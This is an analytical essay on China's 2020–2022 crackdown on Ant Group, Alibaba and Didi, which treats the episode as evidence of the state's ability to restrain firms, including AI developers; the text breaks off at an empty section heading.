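# China's 2020–2022 platform crackdown as evidence of the party-state's power to restrain technology firms

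## The crackdown and the question it raises about AI

Between November 2020 and mid-2022, Chinese regulators acted against the country's largest internet companies in what journalists and scholars usually call the tech crackdown. They began by stopping the share sale of Ant Group, a payments and lending company affiliated with the online retailer Alibaba, two days before trading was to start. They later fined Alibaba, removed the ride-hailing company Didi from app stores, cut the hours children may play online games, and banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects. Lilian Zhang's *A timeline of China’s 32-month Big Tech crackdown* puts the loss in the companies' market value in the trillions of dollars. Officials eased the pressure from 2022, but public enforcement returned in a narrower form in 2026.

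China's regulators are part of a party-state, a system in which Communist Party bodies direct the government and some bodies belong to both. Until 2020 the party-state had mostly left internet companies alone. In *Agility Over Stability*, Angela Zhang (2022) described how its approach shifted within a few months from lax and tolerant to one of the most forceful anywhere. That speed is a large part of why the episode is relevant to artificial intelligence, since a government that can act so quickly against its most successful companies might also be able to slow the ones that build advanced AI.

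### China's platform companies before 2020

A platform company runs an online service that connects many users or sellers. Alibaba connects shops with buyers, Meituan connects restaurants with diners, and Didi connects passengers with drivers. Tencent runs social networks, games and a payment service. Angela Zhang cites a figure of six trillion dollars for China's digital economy in 2020, second only to America's and close to 40% of China's GDP. This broad measure covers far more than the platforms. China also accounted for more than half of the world's online retail sales.

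A few firms held most of each market. Alibaba had 61% of online retail sales in 2019, down from 76% in 2015, and Meituan had about two-thirds of online food ordering from 2018 to 2020, according to the legal scholar Liyang Hou. Alibaba or Tencent also backed many of the platforms in food delivery, ride-hailing, travel booking and tutoring, according to Caixin's *No More Regulatory Blind Eye for Internet M&A* (2021). The government had helped all these platforms grow, notably by blocking foreign rivals through the internet controls known as the Great Firewall.

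The government also regulated technology firms lightly. Hou describes the official line before 2020 as "tolerant and prudent", which in practice meant almost no regulation. China's Anti-Monopoly Law had been in force since 2008, but internet companies usually did not report their mergers, and regulators, in Caixin's words, "often turned a blind eye". Ye wrote in *Beijing’s decision to block Tencent’s Douyu-Huya merger deal* that the government had never refused a merger in the technology sector before that one, which was between two game-streaming sites in which Tencent held stakes. The extent of the unreported mergers became clear only later. Of the 107 decisions on platforms that the market regulator had issued by the end of 2024, Hou counts 102 that concerned mergers the companies had never reported.

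Angela Zhang argues that there was so little enforcement for so long because the top leaders wanted innovation and new businesses, so the regulators under them avoided any action that might hurt growth. The companies lobbied to keep it that way, and censorship muted public complaints. Little bad news reached the leaders until the problems had grown into a crisis. The leaders then stepped in, and every agency hurried to follow. Her account is a model of incentives, not a record of what officials said to each other, but it fits both the long period of light enforcement and its sudden end.

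### Listing abroad through offshore companies

Regulators were also reluctant because of how the companies raised money. Chinese rules bar foreign ownership in a number of sectors, and companies in those sectors cannot list directly on exchanges abroad. Many of them raised foreign capital anyway through a legal device called the variable interest entity (VIE).

As chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Gensler (2021) explained the device to American investors in *Statement by Chair Gensler on Investor Protection*. An operating company in China sets up a shell company in a place such as the Cayman Islands. The shell signs service and other contracts with the operating company, then sells its own shares on a foreign exchange such as New York's. Accounting rules let the shell include the operating company's results in its own financial statements, so on paper it looks like the whole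 business. But neither the shell nor the people who buy its shares own stock in the operating company.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body to the US Congress, uses Weibo, a Chinese microblogging site, as its example. Investors who bought Weibo stock on the NASDAQ were buying shares in Weibo Corporation of the Cayman Islands. The Commission called the arrangement a work-around for Chinese limits on foreign capital and found that all of China's major internet companies with a US listing used it.

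For years Chinese authorities neither endorsed nor banned the VIE structure. Hou reports that the market regulator hesitated to review mergers between VIE companies because a review might have looked like an endorsement. Caixin goes further, treating such deals as outside the Anti-Monopoly Law at the time. Share sales abroad depended on a similar ambiguity. According to Caixin's *US Stocks Regulator Pauses IPOs of Shell Companies Used by Chinese Firms* (2021), VIE listings did not require formal approval from any Chinese regulator, but a company usually still needed informal approval. Didi did not have this informal approval when it listed in New York.

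StepFun and Moonshot AI, two start-ups that build large language models (the systems behind chatbots), also raised money through this arrangement. Caixin's *Why China Is Cooling on VIE Structures* (April 2026) described the difficult choices they faced over how to list, since unwinding a VIE can delay a share sale by six to twelve months.

### The regulators

Four agencies carried out most of the actions discussed here. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the central bank, led the action on Ant Group. The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) has enforced antitrust law since 2018, when it took over from three agencies. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), a joint Party and state body, oversees online content, data security and much of AI regulation. The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA) approves games for release and limits minors' playing time.

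### Main events, 2020 to 2026

Commentators disagree about when the crackdown ended. Reuters' *China takes steps to ease up on regulatory crackdown as economy slows* (2022) listed signs of relaxation from February 2022 onwards and treated the fine on Didi that July as the end of the year-long investigation into the company. Lilian Zhang wrote that the crackdown lasted 32 months, until Ant was fined in July 2023. Mid-2022 is the better end point for the campaign as a whole, because the government had spent a year reassuring the industry by the time Ant was fined. The South China Morning Post reported that officials were openly praising the platforms in early 2025.

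Public penalties then returned. Chen (2026), in *‘Not a crackdown’*, reported in June that agencies were again summoning companies and naming offenders, though some of the observers he cited saw no return to 2021. The Business Times' *China tech* attributed a one-day fall of 5% in Hong Kong's technology index to one such summons. Xinhua's *China fines 7 e-commerce platforms 3.597 bln yuan* (2026) reported fines for failing to check food vendors' licences, and Xinhua's *Chinese regulator fines Ctrip operator for monopoly abuses* (2026) reported a fine on the country's largest online travel company over its treatment of hotels. AsiaOne's *Chinese regulator fines Baidu $96,600 over live-streaming business acquisition* (2026) reported a much smaller fine in a case involving a Hong Kong firm that the search company Baidu controls.

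| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3 November 2020 | The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspends Ant Group's share sale | Lilian Zhang |
| November 2020 | Authorities summon 27 internet companies over alleged monopolistic conduct and other abuses | Lilian Zhang |
| December 2020 | The government makes stronger antitrust enforcement a priority for the digital economy | Hou |
| 10 April 2021 | SAMR fines Alibaba about 18 billion yuan | Hou |
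| 2 July 2021 | The CAC opens a cybersecurity review of Didi | Angela Zhang |
| 24 July 2021 | New rules ban for-profit tutoring in school subjects | Official notice |
| August 2021 | The NPPA tightens its limits on minors' online gaming | Official notice |
| 8 October 2021 | SAMR fines Meituan about 3.4 billion yuan | Hou |
| 16 March 2022 | Vice-Premier Liu He calls for market-friendly policies | Reuters |
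| 11 April 2022 | The NPPA licenses 45 games after a nine-month freeze | Reuters |
| 29 April 2022 | The Party's Politburo promises support for the platform economy | Reuters |
| 21 July 2022 | The CAC fines Didi $1.2 billion | Reuters |
| July 2023 | Regulators fine Ant Group nearly $1 billion | Lilian Zhang |
| Early 2025 | Senior officials praise platforms as a source of consumption and jobs | South China Morning Post |
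| January 2026 | SAMR opens an investigation of Trip.com | Xinhua |
| 17 April 2026 | SAMR fines seven platforms 3.597 billion yuan over food-delivery violations | Xinhua |
| 25 July 2026 | SAMR orders Trip.com to pay 5.179 billion yuan for abuse of dominance | Xinhua |
| 22 October 2026 | SAMR summons e-commerce platforms over product quality and consumer protection | The Business Times |
| 20 November 2026 | SAMR announces a 500,000-yuan fine on a Baidu-controlled firm for an unapproved acquisition | AsiaOne |

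### From platforms to AI companies

The argument from the crackdown to AI is that a state that could restrain Alibaba could also stop the country's AI companies from racing. The party-state made some of the richest companies in the world give up a share sale, exclusive contracts and a place in the app stores, in each case within months of deciding to act. China's AI companies answer to the same government, and they overlap with the platform companies, since Alibaba and Tencent are both investors in Moonshot AI.

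"Racing" here means developing a technology faster than a firm otherwise would because rivals might get ahead. A company may also hurry because customers are waiting, so speed alone doesn't prove that it is racing. Suppose a laboratory wants six months to test a new model but cuts testing to two after learning that a competitor will release one in two months. The four lost months are the result of racing. Every laboratory might prefer the slower schedule if it could count on the others to keep to it, but none can force the others to do so. A government can force all the laboratories within its borders to slow down by giving them the same order on the same day, but it can't do this to laboratories in other countries.

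The argument depends on three separate questions. The first is ability, or whether the state can make a firm stop or change a given activity. The second is effect, or whether the targeted behaviour changes once the firm has complied. The third is willingness, or whether leaders will accept the economic and strategic harm that comes from using that ability.

Suppose the CAC orders a laboratory in Shanghai to halt a half-finished training run. A training run is the weeks or months of computation, on thousands of specialised chips, during which a model learns from data. This one would produce frontier AI, the term for the most capable current general-purpose models. The order would be an attempt at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of such models.

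To be able to stop a training run, the CAC would have to know that the run existed, reach the people who control the machines and check afterwards that they had obeyed. This was easier in the platform cases. Ant's share sale had a public date, and anyone with a phone could see whether Didi's app was still in the store. A training run goes on inside a data centre, and no customers would notice if it stopped. But a laboratory needs chips, electricity and investors, and officials can use any of these to put pressure on it.

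Even if the laboratory complies and the chips do stop, development may not slow. Its engineers could divide the work into smaller runs, rent computing power abroad, or spend the pause on better training methods and make up the time later. A rival could also hire them. Limits on children's gaming have the same problem, since a game company can lock out every account that belongs to a minor while children keep playing under a parent's name. A regulator's record of compliance therefore does not show whether an order had its intended effect.

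China's leaders would also have to be willing to give the order. Doing so would mean giving up investment and growth, and losing ground to the United States if American laboratories carried on. Outsiders cannot tell from the leaders' silence whether they are willing. In the summer of 2020, Beijing's long tolerance of Alibaba could have been mistaken for weakness, but within a few months the crackdown showed otherwise. If Beijing lets its AI companies race today, it may be unable to stop them, or it may want them to move fast. Angela Zhang gives some reason to take the second explanation seriously. In her view, the crackdown gave the government more leverage to steer technology firms towards cutting-edge work, so that they could keep up with the United States.

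## How regulators stopped Ant Group's share sale

Ant Group grew out of Alipay, a payment service created in 2004 so that buyers and sellers who did not trust each other could trade online. By 2020 Alipay had more than a billion users, and Ant was preparing to sell shares simultaneously in Shanghai and Hong Kong. Caixin Global's *Financial Regulators Summon Jack Ma Ahead of Mega Listing* (2020) put the offering at $34.5 billion. *Chinese officials scupper Ant Group's IPO at the last minute* (2020), a bulletin from the Bank of Finland research institute BOFIT, reported that the share sale would have been the largest ever and would have made Ant more valuable than ICBC, the state-owned bank that is the world's largest by assets.

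### How Ant made money from lending

Ant attracted its users through payments, but by 2020 it earned more revenue from lending. Its main consumer loan products were Huabei, which works like a credit card inside the Alipay app, and Jiebei, which offers small cash loans. The lending business had revenue of 28.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2020, 39.4% of Ant's total and 59.5% more than a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Ant Group IPO filings* (2020). Lending's share of profit was larger, at 47.8%, according to the Chinese news site Kankanews.

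In its prospectus of 27 October 2020, Ant Group reported that consumers owed 1.7 trillion yuan on loans arranged through its platform, and small businesses owed another 0.4 trillion. Ant's subsidiaries had funded only about 2% of this. The rest came either from partner institutions, including about 100 banks, or from securitisation, in which Ant bundled loans together and sold investors the right to the repayments.

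Typically, a shopper applied for a loan in the app, and Ant's software assessed the shopper and passed the application to a partner bank. The bank made its own decision and supplied most or all of the money. It paid Ant a fee that depended on how much credit came through the platform. Ant called this a technology service fee, and its chairman, Eric Jing, told investors that the company was "not a financial institution".

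The PBOC worried that Ant earned fees on all the lending but bore few of the losses. Suppose borrowers fail to repay 5 yuan of every 100 they owe, and each funder loses in proportion to what it lent. With 2% of the funding, Ant loses 0.10 yuan, while the banks and investors lose 4.90. Economists call it moral hazard when a company takes more risk because others will cover the losses.

Angela Zhang argues that individual banks had little bargaining power with Ant, because no other company matched its position in online payments and small loans. Her argument weakens a defence Ant could offer, that the banks checked the loans themselves and would leave if it kept sending them bad borrowers. The PBOC would have to rescue the banks if enough of these loans failed, and it had recently seen online lending go wrong. Ezubao, a website that claimed to match borrowers with individual lenders, turned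 out to be a fraud that cost 900,000 users almost 50 billion yuan, and protests followed in 34 cities.

### From the filing to the suspension

Chinese regulators disagreed about Ant in the months before the sale. The China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), which oversees the stock market, wanted the listing because the Trump administration was threatening to remove Chinese companies from American exchanges, and because Ant would be a prize for the STAR Market, Shanghai's new board for technology shares. The CSRC fast-tracked the listing. Ant published its filings in late August and was taking orders from Hong Kong investors by 27 October.

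In September, however, the PBOC issued rules under which it would supervise Ant as a financial holding company, a parent company that controls several kinds of financial business and must hold capital to back them. That same month, the China Banking and Insurance Regulatory Commission (CBIRC) limited how much small lenders could borrow. At the end of September, Fan Yifei, a PBOC deputy governor, warned that some internet companies were mixing payments with lending in ways that regulators could barely follow.

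On 24 October Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba and Ant's controlling shareholder, spoke at a financial conference in Shanghai. He said China's state banks had a "pawn shop" mentality and called the Basel Accords, the international rules on bank capital, a "club for the elderly". According to Zhang, the speech broke a taboo by openly challenging the financial regulators' authority. She reads it as a last attempt to lobby against rules that Ma already expected.

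The official response took ten days.

- **31 October.** The Financial Stability and Development Committee, which coordinates the financial regulators under Vice-Premier Liu He, decided that similar financial activities should face the same regulation. A newspaper affiliated with the PBOC began a series of commentaries that rebutted Ma's speech point by point.
- **2 November.** The PBOC, the CBIRC, the CSRC and the foreign exchange regulator summoned Ma, Jing and Ant's chief executive, Simon Hu. Their statement gave no details of the meeting. The PBOC and the CBIRC also published draft rules for online small lenders that day.
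- **3 November.** The Shanghai Stock Exchange suspended the listing, and Ant then suspended its Hong Kong listing as well. Ant had been due to announce the allocation of shares the next day and to start trading on 5 November.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020), a one-paragraph letter, cited the summons and a change in the regulation of financial technology. It said that because of these, Ant "may no longer meet the conditions for offering and listing". It did not accuse Ant of breaking any law. Regulators had created the grounds for the suspension themselves. They summoned the executives and published the draft, Ant had to report both to investors as important news, and the exchange then used Ant's report as a reason to stop the sale.

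On 4 November the CSRC defended the suspension, though it had seemed very unlikely to want it. Its spokesperson said that the new rules could greatly affect Ant's business and that a hasty listing would have been irresponsible towards investors, Ni and Wu (2020) reported in *证监会回应蚂蚁集团暂缓上市* for the state-run Global Times. Refunds were simple because no one had yet received shares. Ant and its underwriters formally halted the Shanghai offering on 5 November. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021) describes this as their own decision, which the exchange "respects and supports".

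### What the draft lending rules would have required

The most widely reported clause of the draft concerned joint loans, which an online lender and a bank fund together. Article 15 set the online lender's minimum share at 30%, as Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2020) confirm in *七“严”绝“剧*, a commentary by lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun. A lender that funded 2% of a loan would have had to fund fifteen times as much.

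The prospectus figures give an upper limit for how much more lending Ant would have had to fund under the 30% minimum. The total loan balance was 2.1 trillion yuan (1.7 trillion plus 0.4 trillion), and Ant's subsidiaries were funding 2% of it, or 42 billion. If every loan had been a joint loan, they would have had to fund 630 billion yuan, an increase of 588 billion.

The actual requirement would have been lower, because the clause did not cover loans that a bank funded alone. The summary figures in Ant's prospectus do not separate joint loans from the rest, so the table shows the requirement for different proportions of joint loans.

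| Joint loans as a share of the balance | Minimum funding from Ant | Minimum capital behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 630 billion yuan | 105 billion yuan |
| 50% | 315 billion yuan | about 53 billion yuan |
| 25% | about 158 billion yuan | about 26 billion yuan |

The last column is smaller because an online lender could borrow part of what it lent. Article 12 of the draft let it borrow up to its own net assets through bank and shareholder loans, and up to four times its net assets by issuing bonds and securitised loans. One yuan of capital could therefore support at most six yuan of lending. This calculation leaves out any other loans that Ant had securitised, which would count towards the same borrowing limit. Ni and Wu reported an estimate by people in the industry that Ant's small-loan business would need 140 billion yuan of capital, but did not explain how it was calculated.

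Ant could probably have found that much, since the share sale would have raised about 230 billion yuan at the exchange rate of the time. The greater threat was to Ant's valuation, because having to put its own capital behind its loans would have made it look much more like a bank. Zhang cites an estimate that investors paid four times as much for each yuan of a technology company's profit as for a bank's.

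Other clauses in the draft could have hurt Ant more. An online lender would have needed the national banking regulator's approval to operate outside its home province, which the draft reserved for very few companies. Both of Ant's small-loan companies were registered in Chongqing, a city of about 30 million people, but their borrowers lived all over the country. The draft also limited a person's loans to 300,000 yuan or a third of their average annual income over three years, whichever was lower.

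Wan and colleagues read the draft as giving existing lenders a year to meet most requirements and three years to raise their capital and obtain national approval. The draft did not take effect in the months that followed, and China Justice Observer's legal database entry, *Interim Measures for the Administration of Online Microfinance Business* (2020), lists it as not yet in force. The 30% minimum instead became binding through the CBIRC's rules for banks from 1 January 2022, as the law firm Pinsent Masons' *China tightens online lending rules* explains. Regulators could reach Ant through the banks because they supplied most of the money it lent.

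### Restructuring, Ma's loss of control and the 2023 fine

Regulators stopped the sale in a day, but changing Ant's business took more than two years. The four regulators called Ant in again on 26 December 2020. According to Zhang, they told it to separate payments from lending, meet strict capital requirements and reorganise as a financial holding company, with barriers between its payment, banking, insurance and investment businesses. Speaking for all four, the PBOC deputy governor Pan Gongsheng said that the Party's Central Committee attached great importance to the sound development of financial technology (People's Bank of China, *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks*).

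Ant set up a team to write a plan for its rectification, the supervised period in which a firm must correct its conduct and report to the regulator. The regulators met Ant again on 12 April 2021, according to China Daily's *金融管理部门再次联合约谈蚂蚁集团* (2021). According to the official explanation in Zhejiang Legal Daily (2021), all financial business needed a licence and companies could not use technology to disguise rule-breaking. Ant opened a licensed consumer finance company in June 2021 and moved Huabei and Jiebei into it.

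Ma rarely appeared in public after the speech. In January 2023 Ant announced a new voting arrangement that cut his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%, which ended his control of the company. Ant presented this as an improvement in its governance. Ma kept a financial stake, and in February 2025 he attended a meeting that President Xi Jinping held with private entrepreneurs.

In July 2023 regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries about 7.1 billion yuan, less than the 10.2 billion yuan Ant had earned from lending in the first half of 2020. The encyclopaedia entry *Ant Financial* attributes the fine to failures in corporate governance, consumer protection and the prevention of money laundering. The regulators also announced that the large platforms had corrected most of the serious problems in their financial businesses, so the fine effectively ended the rectification.

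Ant Group did not revive the original sale in these years. By June 2025 there was speculation that its overseas arm, Ant International, might list in Hong Kong, as noted in Caixin Global's *Ant International's First Sustainability Report Reveals Extent of Global Expansion* (2025).

### Punishment for a speech or overdue regulation

Many observers at the time saw the suspension as punishment. Hackett (2020), in *Why regulators sidelined Ant Financial's record-setting IPO*, took it as proof of who was in charge in China. The Columbia University economist Shang-Jin Wei (2020), in *Use Ant Group's IPO Suspension*, called it "an assertion of authority" and thought it might be a response to Ma's speech.

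The timing is the main evidence for this view. Regulators stopped the sale ten days after the speech, although Ant's lending model was already public knowledge and the CSRC had been willing to let the company list. The PBOC's newspaper also published a direct reply to Ma, so officials clearly had the speech in mind. The rules that supposedly made the listing impossible were only a draft with a long transition period. Ant could have published a revised prospectus and sold its shares a few weeks later at a lower price.

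There is also good evidence that regulation was coming anyway. The PBOC was already drafting stricter capital rules for financial technology companies in 2018. In May 2020 the banking regulator proposed making banks responsible for the online loans they made with partners, according to the website of China's State Council. The borrowing limits in Article 12 of the draft repeated those in a September notice. Officials are also unlikely to have written the whole draft, with more than 35 articles on subjects from capital to data systems, in the nine days after Ma spoke.

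The draft rules would have covered all of China's online small-loan companies, of which there were about 250, not just Ant's. Caixin Global's *JD.com's Fintech Unit May Stumble Before IPO* (2020) showed that the finance arm of JD.com, Alibaba's rival in online retail, had a similar problem. It was also preparing to list, and its small-loan companies funded only about 4% of the balance on one of its main loan products. When the PBOC set out its demands in December, the newsletter Pekingnology's *Detailed breakdown of PBoC deputy governor's Q&A on Ant Group* called them "too technical to be persecution", but a government can also use technical rules to punish a company.

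The most likely explanation combines the two. The PBOC had wanted to regulate Ant's lending for years and would probably have done so whether or not Ma had spoken. The speech best explains why the state acted in the last days before trading, when doing so would most embarrass Ant and the CSRC. It may also have helped the PBOC win an argument it had been losing. Angela Zhang also mentions a press report that the leaders were motivated in part by unease about politically connected investors who stood to profit from the sale. If that is right, the speech mattered less.

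Accounts often say that Xi personally ordered the suspension. This claim comes from a single Wall Street Journal article of 12 November 2020, which relied on unnamed officials. The exchange's letter and the CSRC's explanation do not mention Xi. Zhang cites the same article for the regulators' anger at the speech and for the committee's decision of 31 October, so those details in her account do not independently support the claim. The order is plausible, because someone had to overrule a regulator that had backed the largest share sale in history, and Liu He's committee had met only three days before the suspension. The newspaper is well placed, but no official has publicly confirmed its report.

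### A veto over something Ant needed

Whoever gave the order, the state could stop the sale because Ant needed permission to list in Shanghai. Officials only had to withdraw an approval, which the exchange's rules allowed even after the company had taken orders from investors. They did not have to search Ant's offices, prove an offence or win a court case. Hong Kong has its own exchange and regulator, but Ant gave up that listing too. Its business was in mainland China, where it depended on official licences and on banks that the same regulators supervised.

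The agencies also had to agree before the veto, which had been available the whole time, could be effective. A reorganisation of the regulators in 2018 had strengthened the PBOC, but in the summer of 2020 the CSRC was still helping Ant to list while the PBOC was trying to restrain the company.

A veto of this kind works best against something that has not happened yet. Changing how Ant lent money required new rules, a new company, repeated meetings and years of supervision. AI companies that want to list in Shanghai need the same kind of permission, so officials could deny them that source of money. It is less clear whether this would slow their research. Ant never received the proceeds of its 2020 sale, but its payment and finance businesses paid for its AI research and development, which according to Shi (2026) cost 35 billion yuan in 2025, up from 23 billion the year before.

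## Fining Alibaba and removing Didi from the app stores

Regulators stopped Ant's share sale before it happened, but they were too late to prevent Alibaba's conduct or Didi's listing. Alibaba had been pressing merchants to stay off rival sites for years when SAMR opened a case against it. SAMR fined the company and placed it under supervision for three years. Didi's shares were already trading in New York when the CAC announced a review of the company. The CAC stopped Didi from taking on new customers and fined it a year later.

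### The "choose one out of two" demand

Alibaba's shopping sites, Taobao and Tmall, compete for merchants with sites such as JD.com. Merchants generally prefer to sell on several sites because each reaches different buyers. Alibaba told many leading brands that they had to pick between its sites and a rival's, a practice known in China as "choose one out of two".

SAMR's decision of 10 April 2021 describes the practice. Alibaba sorted merchants into seven grades and made the demand of those in the top three, whose brands attracted the most shoppers. Some merchants signed agreements that made Alibaba's sites their only online sales channel in China. More often, Alibaba made the demand orally while negotiating a contract or a place in a sales event. It told brands not to open flagship stores on rival sites, or to downgrade existing ones or limit their stock. Before big sales events such as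 Singles' Day on 11 November, it sometimes just sent a merchant screenshots of a rival's promotional pages.

Alibaba monitored rival sites to see which merchants had disobeyed. It took away some merchants' prominent places in sales events and put others on a "grey list" that barred them from the events until they complied and passed a check. As a harsher penalty, it pushed merchants' goods down the search results or removed them from the results entirely. SAMR found that most merchants on the grey list gave in.

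Merchants had little choice, since Alibaba dominated online retail and kept 98% of its shoppers from one year to the next. Alibaba's demand for exclusivity also hurt rivals more than the loss of a few brands would suggest, because of what economists call a network effect. When a well-known brand leaves a site, some shoppers follow it, and with fewer shoppers the site is worth less to the brands that remain.

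JD.com complained to regulators about the practice in 2015. Two years later it sued Alibaba for 1 billion yuan, alleging that the practice went back to 2013. The authorities took no substantial action until 2020, although the Anti-Monopoly Law already barred a dominant company from requiring its trading partners to deal only with it without good reason. Antitrust work was divided among three agencies before 2018, which may explain part of the delay, but SAMR then had sole charge for more than two years before it opened a case. The delay was probably due more to the authorities' reluctance to act than to a lack of legal power.

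### A decision in 107 days

SAMR opened its investigation on 24 December 2020, according to Digital Policy Alert's *State Administration for Market Regulation Investigation into Alibaba Group*, and issued its decision 107 days later. Officials made on-site inspections, questioned rivals and merchants, and collected minutes of executives' meetings and messages from DingTalk, Alibaba's workplace chat app. The law firm Slaughter and May compares the 107 days with the 15 months Chinese authorities spent investigating Qualcomm, the American chipmaker they fined in 2015.

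European cases against platforms have taken far longer. The European Commission opened its case over Google's shopping service in November 2010 and fined the company 2.42 billion euros in June 2017, more than six and a half years later. Google spent part of that time in settlement negotiations that failed, and it fought the fine in the EU's courts until 2024.

Alibaba did not contest the fine. SAMR sent it formal notice of the charges on 6 April 2021, and Wolters Kluwer's *China's antitrust penalty for Alibaba* explains that SAMR could issue its decision four days later because the company had waived its right to comment, defend itself or ask for a hearing. Alibaba could still have sought a review or gone to court within 60 days, but the penalty would have stayed in force during the challenge. If it had withheld payment, SAMR could have added 3% of the fine, about 547 million yuan, for each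 day of delay. Caixin (2021) reported that Alibaba said it accepted the penalty "with sincerity". It had good reason not to argue, since the financial regulators were deciding the future of its affiliate Ant that same month.

The case also looks fast because of the start date used. SAMR had been studying competition among internet companies since 2019, and in November 2020 it published draft guidelines that covered "choose one out of two". If the count starts with JD.com's complaint in 2015, the Chinese authorities took more than five years to reach a decision, not much less than the Commission, and moved quickly only after they had decided to act.

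### How SAMR calculated the fine

Alibaba's sales in China in 2019, the last full year before the investigation opened, were 455.712 billion yuan. SAMR set the fine at 4% of this:

0.04 × 455.712 billion = 18.228 billion yuan, or about $2.8 billion.

The law let SAMR choose any rate from 1% to 10%, as the Alibaba-owned South China Morning Post reported. The table applies several rates to Alibaba's sales, including those Slaughter and May gives for Qualcomm and the packaging company Tetra Pak.

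| Rate | Fine on Alibaba's 2019 sales | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.557 billion yuan | Legal minimum |
| 4% | 18.228 billion yuan | SAMR's decision on Alibaba |
| 7% | 31.900 billion yuan | Tetra Pak case |
| 8% | 36.457 billion yuan | Qualcomm case |
| 10% | 45.571 billion yuan | Legal maximum |

Slaughter and May suggests that Alibaba earned the lower rate by cooperating. SAMR did cite the company's internal investigation and that it had stopped the practice. Caixin noted that the sum did not include repayment of illegal income.

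The fine was still the largest in the history of Chinese antitrust enforcement, three times Qualcomm's, but Alibaba could afford it. The fine came to about 0.44% of the company's December 2020 market value of 4.12 trillion yuan. Alibaba's shares rose sharply on the next trading day, according to the Financial Times' *Alibaba shares soar after record antitrust fine*. Executives had told analysts that they knew of no other specific investigation into the company's business. Investors had apparently been more worried about what regulators might do next than about losing 18 billion yuan.

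SAMR fined Meituan in October 2021 for making similar demands of restaurants. The fine was more than $533 million (Qu, 2024, *Alibaba Completes Three-Year Regulatory Overhaul After Antitrust Fine*), a little under a fifth of Alibaba's.

### Whether exclusive dealing stopped

SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop restricting merchants' business and promotions on rival sites, and to report on its progress within 15 days. It also issued a guidance document with sixteen instructions, which Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba* translated in full. Many of these went well beyond exclusive dealing. Alibaba had to report mergers when the law required, publicly announce when it demoted a merchant in search results, and open more of its data and payment systems to other companies. It had to submit a rectification plan by 30 April 2021 and then report on its compliance each year for three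 years.

The rectification formally ended on 30 August 2024, when SAMR announced that Alibaba had "completely stopped" the practice, according to China Fund News' *The SAMR Announced Alibaba’s Three-Year Antitrust Review Comes to a Close* (2024). SAMR said it had inspected and evaluated the company, but the published account contained no figures. A simple test would have been to count how many leading brands had flagship stores on both Tmall and JD.com in 2020 and in 2024, since the stores are publicly visible.

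SAMR also had a reason to announce success. The economy was slowing, and Qu noted that regulators had become more supportive of technology companies over the previous two years. According to a Bloomberg report in The Edge Malaysia (2024), the announcement was a sign that Beijing wanted to show its support for the internet industry.

Alibaba probably did stop demanding exclusivity openly. After 2021, a written exclusivity clause would have been plain proof of a violation, and an aggrieved merchant could have taken it to an agency that had already ruled against Alibaba. Subtler pressure is harder to rule out. Most of the original demands were oral, and Pekingnology predicted in 2021 that Alibaba would find other ways to "incentivize" merchants. For example, if Tmall gave its best search positions to brands that spent their whole advertising budget there, many brands might leave JD.com without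 being told to.

Alibaba was slower to open its sites to competitors. Taobao and Tmall kept blocking WeChat Pay, rival Tencent's payment service, long after regulators had told Alibaba in the guidance to open up. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* describes slow progress until late 2023, when the big companies began cutting weak side businesses during the economic downturn. The timing suggests that Alibaba opened up at least partly for commercial reasons.

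### Didi's listing in New York

Fortune (2021) reported in the week after Didi's listing that the company had 377 million users in China and handled 88% of the country's ride-hailing trips. It therefore had data on where a large part of the urban population lived, worked and travelled.

In the weeks before the listing, CAC officials asked about the security of Didi's network and the sensitivity of the information on its maps. They cautioned the company to wait until it had thoroughly reviewed its security, according to press reports summarised by Fortune (2021). Didi said it never received an explicit warning. Feng, Pan and colleagues, in *Didi Chuxing ‘forced its way’ to a New York listing*, cited a source who said Didi went ahead before the CAC had fully cleared it. A person close to the company told the Wall Street Journal that investors were pressing for a payout, Euronews (2021) reported.

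These accounts rely on unnamed sources, but they can be reconciled with Didi's denial. The CAC had never stopped a Chinese company from listing abroad and, as Fortune pointed out, technically had no power to do so. Its officials could only advise Didi to wait. Didi may have understood the advice and decided it was free to ignore it.

Didi went public on 30 June 2021, raising $4.4 billion. On 2 July the CAC announced a cybersecurity review and suspended the registration of new users. Two days later it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, and it soon extended the order to 25 other Didi apps. People who already had the main app could still use it to order a car. Didi lost $38 billion in market value within a month.

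Fortune (2021) carried a report in November 2021 that regulators had asked Didi to leave the New York exchange, though they might still withdraw the request. In December, Didi announced that it would leave and list in Hong Kong instead. That plan stalled in March 2022, when the CAC told Didi's executives that they had still not met its security requirements, and the shares fell 44%. Didi left the New York exchange in June with its apps still banned and no new listing arranged.

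The CAC, which had no formal power to stop Didi from listing in New York, got the company to delist by restricting its business in China. But it could not fully undo the listing, as Didi kept the $4.4 billion it had raised and much of the loss fell on the investors who had bought its shares.

On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion). It also fined the chief executive, Cheng Wei, and the president, Jean Liu, 1 million yuan each. Caixin's *Didi Fined $1.2 Billion for National Security and Data Violations* (2022) put Didi's 2021 revenue at 178 billion yuan, so the fine was about 4.5% of that. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) explains that the maximum under the Personal Information Protection Law is 5%, so the CAC went much closer to its legal limit than SAMR had with Alibaba.

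IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, relayed a report that Didi would be able to restore its apps and list in Hong Kong after paying the fine. The CAC did not let Didi register new users again until January 2023, six months after the fine and eighteen months after the ban began. Didi's shares continued to trade in the United States outside the main exchanges.

### What the two regulators published

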